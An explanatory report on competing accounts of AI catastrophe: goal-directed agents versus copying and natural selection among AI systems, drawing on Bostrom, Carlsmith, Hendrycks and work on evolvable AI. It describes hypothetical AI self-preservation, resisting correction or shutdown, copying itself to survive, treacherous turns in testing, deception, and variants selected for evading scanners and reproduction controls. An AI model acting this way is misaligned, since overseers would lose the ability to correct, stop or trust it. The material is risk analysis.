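# AI catastrophe from copying and selection, without goals or agency

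## Goals, agency, copying and selection defined

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence large enough to affect a whole society or the whole human species. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "catastrophic" only for risks that would affect about a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. They call risks that allow no recovery "existential". In the most familiar accounts, the cause is an AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not want. In other accounts, programs or models are copied, the kinds that multiply fastest become common, and those kinds cause harm, whether or not any system aimed to cause it.

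The answer matters because people choose defences using threat models, which describe what could cause harm, by what steps and under what conditions. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause to find the points where someone could intervene. Their headings are misuse, where a person intends harm; misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what people intended; and systemic risk, which grows out of the way AI fits into economies and institutions. Harm from copying fits none of these neatly. It is closest to systemic risk, since nobody need intend it, but it has a more definite source, a population of copies that someone could in principle count. Grey and Segerie concede that many of the 1,600 or so AI risks in one catalogue fit no single heading.

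In 2026, researchers still disagreed about the source of the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, had attributed it to agency and proposed building powerful AI without agency. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, described a separate danger from AI systems that can evolve and called for immediate regulation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a grave threat but thought it was further off than they did.

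### Goals and agency

A system is goal-directed if it steers towards the same outcome from many starting points and around obstacles. A thermostat is goal-directed in a very limited way, because it brings a room to 20 degrees from above or below and can compensate for an open window up to a point. Agency also requires the capacity to choose actions for their expected effects, in pursuit of goals that last over time. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, increasing with a system's goal-directedness, its intelligence and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances.

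A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. By itself, it turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal, carries out the actions it proposes and keeps feeding the results back to it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even a deliberately non-agentic system into an agent this way. One set of weights can drive many agents at the same time. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a case from September 2026 in which OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem.

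In everyday speech, we attribute goals to far simpler things. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, or assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. The stance works on people and chess computers, and an electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how lightning "wants" the best way to ground. We can likewise describe a virus, which Dennett elsewhere calls "a string of nucleic acid with attitude", as wanting to spread. This description yields good predictions, and we can use it without supposing that the virus represents hosts, copies or anything else.

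Dennett allows that some systems have richer inner states than others, but he would not have accepted a clean division between things that really have beliefs and things we merely treat as if they had. A thermostat's inner state could as easily regulate the water in a tank, while the inner states of a system with many senses and many options make sense only in its own surroundings. He also thinks the stance is worth taking only when we gain something by it. A lectern behaves exactly like an agent that wishes to stay where it is, but we gain nothing by saying so, since we already knew it would not move. Similarly, saying that a simple computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help, wants something adds little to what we can learn from reading its code. When an AI agent has met an obstacle, the stance may be the only practical way to guess what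 it will do next.

### Copying and selection

Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" to extend the idea of a gene to other things, and defined it as anything in the universe of which copies are made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a narrower type, which Dawkins called an active replicator, whose own features influence its chances of being copied. This report uses "replicator" in the narrower sense from here on because that sense is the useful one in discussions of AI. A replicator in this sense does not have to do the copying itself. Genes depend on elaborate molecular machinery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) compares them to a page on a photocopier, where the machine may do all the work but we are interested in the page. Similarly, a model's weights do not have to copy themselves when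 a company installs them on another thousand machines.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy produces. A replicator spreads when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. Fitness is the expected number of copies that a particular variant leaves. A variant can have high fitness without being good or having any intent.

Selection is the change in a population that follows when some inherited variants leave more copies than others. The standard statement of what it needs comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

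- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The listed conditions do not require genes, life or purpose, and Lewontin points out that they do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

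His plainest example involves no organisms. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory mixed a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a substance that slows copying. With the substance present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0; without it, both doubled every minute. Given enough raw material and the substance, the mutant would be more than a thousandfold ahead by the time the original had doubled ten times. The population became resistant because a variant that happened to copy well took over, not because any molecule looked for a way around the obstacle, as an agent would.

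Copying alone does not produce selection. Suppose a program places three exact copies of itself on other machines, and each copy does the same. R is 3, and the program may fill every machine it can reach, but all the copies are identical, so the makeup of the population does not change. If the copies vary but do not pass on their differences, there is still no selection, because each generation starts afresh. Müller and colleagues write that the self-copying seen in experiments with AI systems is not yet a result of evolution, though it could make evolution possible.

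Philosophers have since found faults in Lewontin's wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's fitness from then on. Counting offspring can also mislead. In one of his cases every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Each leaves exactly two offspring, and yet A takes over. The daily growth factor λ of each type solves

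Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x) = 1,

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives λ = 2, and for B it gives √2, about 1.41. Starting from one of each, ten days produce 1,024 of A and 32 of B. For anything that can copy itself in seconds, then, fitness has to mean copies per unit of time.

Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, so selection can still act on changes that software engineers make on purpose, although it then explains less of the result. He treats a breeder's choices as the same process as natural selection, at least for the purposes of biology. Whether the difference matters for safety is disputed. He also argues that selection does not strictly need replicators, because it is enough that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others.

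Under these definitions, AI can easily become subject to selection. Lo and Zhao argue that families of models are already copied through deployment and through distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an old one. They vary through training, and they compete for computing power, money and attention. In Lo and Zhao's account, none of this requires "any intention to reproduce". *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion paper, adds that an AI system may come to produce variants of itself and choose among them, which would make its decisions part of the evolutionary process. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) shares the concern about selection, although it argues that no physical system could compute the goals that existential-risk scenarios assume. It advises against letting AI agents replicate, because copies that vary would undergo selection for "virality".

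### Three meanings of "no goals"

People who say that AI could cause a catastrophe without goals may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

They may mean only that the system has no goal of doing harm. Almost nobody in the debate denies this. Bengio and colleagues emphasize agency, but they say the AI in their scenarios is not malicious and harms people while trying to achieve something else. The makers of a system can also lack malice. Dawkins's essay *Viruses of the Mind* says that the Internet Worm of 1988 was not very maliciously intended, but that it got out of control and clogged around 6,000 computers within a day.

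A stronger claim is that the system has no goal that lasts beyond its task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug plans, tries things, checks the result and stops. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make agents safer, because a system that looks only a short way ahead cannot work out a long, complicated plan. That reasoning is sound for a single run, but it applies less to what passes from one run to the next. If the text, code or weights left by one run shape the next, a lineage of runs could persist and change for years even if none of them planned more than a few hours ahead.

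The strongest claim is that there is no goal at all, as in the tube of RNA. This claim is hard to make of a working AI agent, which has at least the task somebody gave it, but easier to make of a passage of text that agents hand on, or of a whole population. Lo and Zhao model a population mathematically. An "aligned" AI instance uses some of its resources to serve people, a "self-directed" one uses everything for its own replication, and they work out which becomes common. "Self-directed" describes only where the resources go and doesn't imply a plan. The outcome can be good or bad even without a plan. In the model, selection can favour helpful behaviour when people take care to restore the systems that helped them after a failure, but not once AI systems can recover well enough without people.

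So the quarrel between the two families of accounts is over lasting goals, and over whether anything need have a goal at all.

### Four cases

Whether something copies itself and whether it pursues a goal are separate matters, and all four combinations are easy to illustrate.

| Case | Copies itself? | Pursues a goal? | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single system maximising one quantity | No | Yes | It takes any step that raises the quantity, including steps that hurt people |
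| A simple worm | Yes | No | The copies use up computers and networks |
| A rogue AI that copies itself to survive | Yes | Yes | It acts to prevent a shutdown, and the copies make one harder |
| A market crash caused by trading programs | No | No | Each sale lowers the price and sets off more sales |

The classic case is the single maximiser. Arguments for it try to show that capable systems will tend to act as if they were maximising something. It becomes dangerous through instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for very different goals. In the rogue AI case, copying is another of these steps. Bengio and colleagues observe that an AI trying to preserve itself could run as many copies as its computing resources allow, which no isolated human can do.

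The market crash needs the most care, because a trading program does have a purpose in its owner's eyes. But a rule that sells whenever a price falls below a limit is about as goal-directed as a thermostat, and no program in the market steers towards the crash. Grey and Segerie make the general point that systemic risks do not require any single AI system to behave badly. A crash like this can happen without copying as well as without goals, so showing that AI could do great damage without goals does not show that replication or selection played any part.

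An observer who finds copies of an AI system on many machines might not know which row applies. The copies may be there because copying served a goal, or because the variants that happened to get copied are the ones that remain. Blocking the route by which they spread would help distinguish the two cases. A capable agent would start looking for another route at once, while a mere replicator would stay blocked until a variant arose that could get through. The test has limits because selection can itself produce agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for AI systems that are more agentic and autonomous.

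## The view that catastrophe needs a goal-directed agent

In accounts that centre on a goal-directed agent, the harm comes from what the agent does to reach its goal. The goal might be as harmless as calculating more digits of pi.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He described several "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that a goal-seeking system will try to understand and improve its own workings. It will make its goals more precise, eventually expressing them as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the system values it. It will then protect that function from change, protect itself from damage, and gather resources.

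In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) organised the argument around two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be, so a highly intelligent system could care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis lets us predict some of the steps that even such a system would take towards its goal.

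Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can do more for that goal if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. Its current goal also gives it a reason to avoid being given a new one, because it would then stop working toward the current one. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners.

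Resources are useful for almost any goal, even one that looks small. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources to check the count, if it had no better use for those resources.

A goal-directed system would resist correction for the same reasons. A company that finds a wrong goal in its system will want to switch the system off or retrain it, and either would stop the system from reaching that goal. A capable system would foresee this and cooperate only while doing so served its goal. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might behave well for years, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

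### Carlsmith's premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the argument into a series of claims about the years up to 2070. The report is Carlsmith (2021), *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, and David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique, condenses it to six premises:

- Possibility: people will be able to build powerful, agentic AI systems at an affordable cost.
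- Incentives: they will have strong reasons to do so.
- Alignment difficulty: systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
- Power-seeking: some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that matter.
- Disempowerment: this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

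In Carlsmith's version, each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Six premises with an 80% chance each would give the conclusion about a 26% chance. Carlsmith estimated roughly 5% by 2070 and raised this to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

The later version of the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is about systems with three properties, none of which a simple computer worm has. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or military strategy. They make plans using models of the world and carry them out. They also have "strategic awareness", which means they could use those models to work out, for example, what would happen if they tried to stop people from turning them off.

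A system could acquire a wrong goal in several ways. Its developers may specify the goal badly. Bengio and colleagues compare specifying a goal to writing a law without loopholes, which is difficult because people who gain from a loophole will work hard to find it. The system may also learn a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour during training. Or it might take over the mechanism that rewards it, which would give it a reason to secure power and resources to keep the rewards coming.

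Testing may not reveal the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists among its preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in training and differently afterwards, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn.

### Copying as a means

In this view, copying is one of the things an agent might decide to do. Omohundro's later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), treats it as protection against damage. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a given year. The chance of losing all three that year is 0.1%. Copies in distant places are less likely to be destroyed together, so the system also has a reason to spread them out. The original will still usually protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment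 to its goals than of anyone else's.

In Bostrom's larger example, a superintelligent agent might build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and reproduce themselves. One successful launch would be enough to gradually colonise much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to plan and to defend itself.

In both cases, the number of copies depends on the agent's plan, so the agent would make fewer if more would attract a security team's attention. Selection involves no plan, and a variant that copies itself less will become rarer unless copying less happens to help it last. The agent would also have reason to prevent the heritable variation that selection needs, at least in its copies' goals, since a copy with different goals might work against it.

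### The money pump

The argument so far assumes that a capable system will have goals in a strong sense, rather than a collection of habits. One defence of this assumption is based on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will give up things it values for nothing, as in the usual example of a money pump.

Imagine an AI purchasing agent that holds $100 and a contract with a data centre in Austin. It prefers Boston to Austin, Chicago to Boston, and Austin to Chicago, and it will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It considers each offer without looking ahead. A dealer makes three offers:

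| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin contract and $1 | Boston contract | $99 |
| 2 | Boston contract and $1 | Chicago contract | $98 |
| 3 | Chicago contract and $1 | Austin contract | $97 |

The agent preferred each swap to keeping the contract it had, yet it now has the contract it started with and $3 less. After 33 rounds it would have $1 left.

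No utility function fits these preferences. If u is the value the agent assigns to a contract, its preferences require u(Boston) > u(Austin), u(Chicago) > u(Boston) and u(Austin) > u(Chicago). Together these make u(Austin) greater than itself. If the agent ranked the three cities consistently, the dealer could not lead it through a series of trades back to the contract it started with.

To extend the argument to risky choices, its defenders turn to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and its expected utility is

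EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The theorem identifies the agents whose preferences we can represent as maximising this quantity. They are exactly the agents that meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
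- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after we mix the same share of a third gamble into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.

The last step is that an advanced system will stop wasting things it values, so it will come to meet these conditions and act as a maximiser. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (existential risk), explains why that would be worrying. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but if energy is short, each needs the energy the other is using. A maximiser could have the same conflict with everybody.

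Current language models fall short of the conditions. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) cites research that used money pumps to exploit the models' circular preferences, and a study in which models that reasoned for longer came closer to meeting the conditions.

### Two objections to coherence arguments

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that coherence alone predicts nothing, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action, and define

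U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot does after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot counts as a perfect maximiser because it scores the maximum at every moment, although it gathers no resources and resists no one. The purchasing agent also counts as a maximiser if it wanted to hold each of the three contracts in turn. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) compares this to a trip to Paris. A traveller who pays to fly there and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump. Shah does expect people to build goal-directed agents, but the reasons for expecting this come from facts about people and training, not from the theorem.

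Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. The preferences a system actually has are what matter, and a utility function invented for it afterwards may not match them. In one example, an assistant program buys its owner a $5-a-week gym membership. It upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. If the program really values both its owner's money and access to the gym, it has a reason to weigh them more consistently, and doing so will probably help it pursue both more effectively.

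Grace names three ways this pressure could arise. A system may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or coherent systems may beat incoherent ones in competition. This competition is selection if the winners are the ones that get copied, so a defence of the goal-directed view may depend on the process central to the rival view. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

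Another reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the logic but focuses on systems that are useful to model as maximisers. Shah's function for the robot only records what the robot does, so nobody could use it to predict the next twitch. Describing a chess program as trying to win, however, helps a good deal in predicting its next move. This distinction is close to Dennett's test for when the intentional stance is worth taking. It explains why Shah's robot seems irrelevant, but it does not show that advanced systems will pass the test.

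The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step, arguing that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk losing something for nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about representing preferences, not about losses. Dutch book arguments involve sets of bets that are certain to cost the agent money, but they constrain only its beliefs about probabilities.

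Completeness is the main weak point. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if we add a dollar to the egg. They are not indifferent, because then the extra dollar would make them choose the egg. If they start with the egg and the dollar, a dealer might try to exploit them by offering the album for both, and then the egg alone for the album. Accepting both trades would leave them a dollar short, but nothing in their preferences forces them to do so. They can prevent the loss by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down, which in this case means keeping the album. Someone with this policy avoids the loss but does not maximise expected utility, because their preferences are incomplete.

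Thornley's argument shows that an agent can avoid losses from circular trades without being a maximiser. It doesn't help the purchasing agent, which has a firm preference between every pair of contracts and still trades in a circle.

### Training, markets and weaker agents

Without a theorem, the case depends more on how companies build AI systems and what they want them for. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. If the reward depends on the result of a long task, a system that wanders in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. It would also remove the twitching of Shah's robot. Companies also have incentives to build agents, and Bengio and colleagues report that the leading ones are concentrating on general-purpose agents that plan and act across almost all human tasks. Carlsmith adds that agency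 could be a by-product of sophistication, even if nobody wanted it.

Grace accepts that there will be demand for systems with goals of some kind but doubts that they will be much like maximisers. Exact maximisation is too hard to compute, so every real system falls short, and the size of the shortfall matters. A thermostat is at one extreme, and the other extreme is a system that would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace thinks there is plenty of room for "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely without searching for new routes to it. For example, a robot could keep a house tidy by following a vast list of fixed responses, and nothing in the list would push it to become more coherent.

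A system that did try to correct itself might fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, now values bananas and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples.

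Grace also argues that customers may not want maximisers. If a small error in its goal makes a maximiser destructive, it is also a poor product. Many employers would rather hire someone who follows the rules than someone who advances the company in ways nobody foresaw. An AI system might try to make Walmart profitable much as a manager would, by forecasting demand and drawing up strategies, without ever considering taking over the world.

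*Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* replies that such pseudo-agents sound like the first general AI systems people will build, not the superintelligent ones that come later. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers Grace's points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. In one of Grace's scenarios, buyers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, as the image generator DALL-E does, and companies had little trouble avoiding agents. Companies have since rushed to build agents instead, which gives Grace's critics some support. But an agent that fixes a bug and stops could easily be a pseudo-agent, so its commercial success is weak evidence of how close such systems are to maximisers.

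Thorstad raises a different objection, which would apply even if AI systems had clear goals. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Showing that power is useful for most goals therefore does not show that most agents will seek it, let alone that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as Carlsmith's conclusion requires. Some researchers have tried to support the argument mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), for example, set out to prove that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that their theorem does not show that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity either.

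Thorstad also thinks the known cases of wrong goals are too mild to support a forecast of catastrophe. One program learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a language model would avoid this kind of mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because it shows only that the model can recognise an atrocity when someone describes one. The concern is what a system will do in the middle of a long task when training has rewarded it for finishing. But defenders of Carlsmith's argument still need to answer Thorstad's distinction between useful and irresistible goals, which does not depend on the test.

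### The case against catastrophe without an agent

Even if all of Carlsmith's premises are true, they show only that a goal-directed agent would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The main argument that a catastrophe requires such an agent is a separate one, about what happens when people fight back.

*Power seeking AI and existential risk* contrasts power-seeking AI with passive risks such as nuclear waste. Waste can leak and be very hard to clean up, but it cannot respond to the clean-up plan. An agent with strategic awareness could anticipate plans to stop it and work around them, for example by behaving well until testing was over or by securing a second source of computing power before anyone cut off the first. If selection happened to produce such an agent, a holder of this view would say that the danger was the agent, and that selection was another way of making it, along with training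 and deliberate design.

Selection without an agent involves no planning. It favours variants only for past success, so it cannot favour one because it would get past a defence that nobody has built yet, or because it would make fewer copies now but more later. Defenders can plan ahead and accept short-term losses for later gains. They can study how a program spreads, close the route it uses and prepare for variants that do not exist yet. On this view, mindless copies may do great damage, but people will eventually bring R below 1 because they can think ahead, provided they can act faster than new variants arise.

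## The view that selection makes AI dangerous whatever anyone intends

Planning ahead helps defenders only if they are free to act on their plans. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will take away much of this freedom. He argues that companies and armies will adopt whichever AI systems keep them ahead of their rivals, and that the systems that spread this way will tend to harm people, even if neither the designers nor the systems intend it.

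### Hendrycks's premises

The argument's two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because an army, a hospital and a marketing firm want different things from them. They will pass on features, which Hendrycks calls retention. This happens even when engineers train a new model from scratch, because they reuse the designs and data that worked before. Finally, some systems will spread faster than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, whose designs can spread even though browsers have no goals. Users left Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built Explorer's replacement, Edge,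 on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

So far this shows only that some selection will occur. Hendrycks also expects competition to prevent people from doing all the selecting themselves and doing it wisely. A company may check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months without having to correct anything it will drop the checks to save money, and rivals that keep theirs will fall behind. Armies face stronger pressure. Commanders who think that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them may well take that risk if they believe that refusing means certain defeat by an enemy that has already done so. Competition also selects among companies, but Hendrycks is mainly concerned with which AI systems they adopt.

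The second premise depends on an unusual definition of selfishness. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others. In lecture slides of the same title, Hendrycks writes that selfishness is "defined behaviorally, not as a matter of intent". When a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother is ready to mate again sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread without any lion knowing about genes. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a person.

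The slides treat deception similarly. Camouflage deceives by fixed design, while a mockingbird that feigns injury to draw a predator away from its young relies on trial and error. A chimpanzee that misleads others about hidden food needs some idea of what they believe. On this account, selection could produce AI systems that mislead people before any AI system could plan a lie.

Hendrycks argues that selfish variants will tend to win because they have more options. An AI agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything open to an agent that must never break it, and more, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. He also doubts that the mechanisms that lead animals to help each other would protect people from AI. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has something to offer, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Helping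 relatives spreads shared genes, but AI systems will have far more in common with one another than with us.

The broad definition makes the second premise easier to defend but less alarming. Under it, even a power loom that put weavers out of work counts as selfish. Anything that spreads must have features that help it spread, so Hendrycks needs to show that in AI these features will seriously harm people. His examples make this plausible but don't establish how common such features will be. When he turns to catastrophe, he also brings intent back into the argument, writing that the problem becomes "especially hazardous if AIs intend to act selfishly", since such agents could plan around people's defences.

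Bostrom, reasoning from AI systems' goals, expected instrumental convergence. Hendrycks instead expects "fitness convergence", in which different AI systems come to share whatever traits help them spread. These traits need not include hoarding power or even staying alive. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder, for example, can still help spread its genes by protecting relatives that carry them. An AI obsessed with paperclips might do badly among rivals without the obsession. Hendrycks therefore thinks the degree of danger depends on how varied AI systems are, how fast they change and how hard their makers compete.

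### The Price equation and a 5% advantage

The mathematics behind the argument is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one round of copying to the next. If copies are exactly like their parents, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where:

- z is the amount of the trait an individual has, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one round.
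- w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copies and trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency.

A hypothetical coding assistant has two versions. One happens to store its project notes in a format that competing products read badly, so slightly fewer customers switch away from it. As a result, the supplier makes 5% more copies of this variant than of the ordinary version each round. The variant starts as 1% of the population.

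Let z be 1 for the variant and 0 for the ordinary version, so that z̄ is the variant's share, p. Let w be 1.05 for the variant and 1 for the ordinary version. The covariance is then p(1 − p) × 0.05. In the first round p is 0.01, so the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.000495. Dividing by w̄, which is 1.0005, makes almost no difference. The share rises from 1% to about 1.05%, which nobody would notice.

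But the ratio of variant to ordinary copies, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by 5% every round. The two are equal when

1.05^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds.

| Rounds | Variant's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 10.4% |
| 94 | 49.8% |
| 150 | 93.8% |
| 188 | 99.0% |

The variant does not try to do any of this. It has no representation of its market share, and its designers may have chosen the format for convenience. The time the takeover needs depends on the length of a round. Reaching half the population would take most of a century with one round a year, but four days with one an hour. This is why Hendrycks strongly emphasizes how quickly people, or AI systems themselves, can produce new versions.

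Copies are not always like their parents, so the full equation has a second term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄.

Here Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its copies, and E is the average over all parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, calls the first part the selection term and the second the mutation term. The mutation term can cancel the selection term. If the supplier found the format and changed it back in 5% of the variant's new copies each round, the variant's relative growth when rare would be 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and it would slowly disappear. If the supplier changed back only 4%, the variant would climb to 16% of the population and stay there. Steadily correcting a small share of copies can therefore eliminate a variant with a small advantage, provided people can recognise the trait.

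The Price equation holds for any population, harmful or harmless, so it cannot be used on its own to predict which traits will go with more copying. It also does not guarantee that fitness will rise. Harris describes what biologists call "survival of the flattest", in which a fast-copying type loses to a slower one because most of the faster type's mutated offspring do badly, while the slower type's remain viable. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

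### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels have since made a similar case from the history of life. The term covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment.

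In an ecosystem, harm doesn't require much intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates its mammalian hosts. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that an AI population that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources people need to survive, because AI systems and people draw on the same resources.

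The institute also warns in its summary that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for ways of escaping it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each program makes four copies per round, and a scanner deletes 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of a variant's. Each ordinary program then leaves an average of 0.4 surviving copies per round (R = 0.4), while each variant leaves 2 (R = 2). A variant that began as 1% of the population would make up more than half of it after three rounds, and would keep spreading after the ordinary program had died out.

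Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute and complete, but the example does not quite support this. If each program made only 1.5 copies per round, the same scanner would give the ordinary program an R of 0.15 and the variant an R of 0.75. The variant would still become a larger share of the population, but both would be dying out. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it keeps every variant's R below 1 and the population disappears before a variant that is better at escaping arises.

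Breeding AI systems has its own danger, because developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without making them harder to control, but they selected for traits such as milk or wool that have little to do with escaping. Müller and colleagues add, in their reply to Boudry, that people will have to judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, for example, 10,000 test tasks have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A system that deceives people may also gain leverage over them, and with it the ability to replicate outside their control, which would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem.

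In practice, it may be hard to tell when this has happened. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but think regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Influence-seeking patterns

Selection can also operate during the training of an AI system, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training tests enormous numbers of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps refining the ones that score well. Some policies may happen to seek influence. These will also score well, because performing well is a way to gain influence, and developers will not be able to tell them apart by score alone from policies that simply do what the developers wanted.

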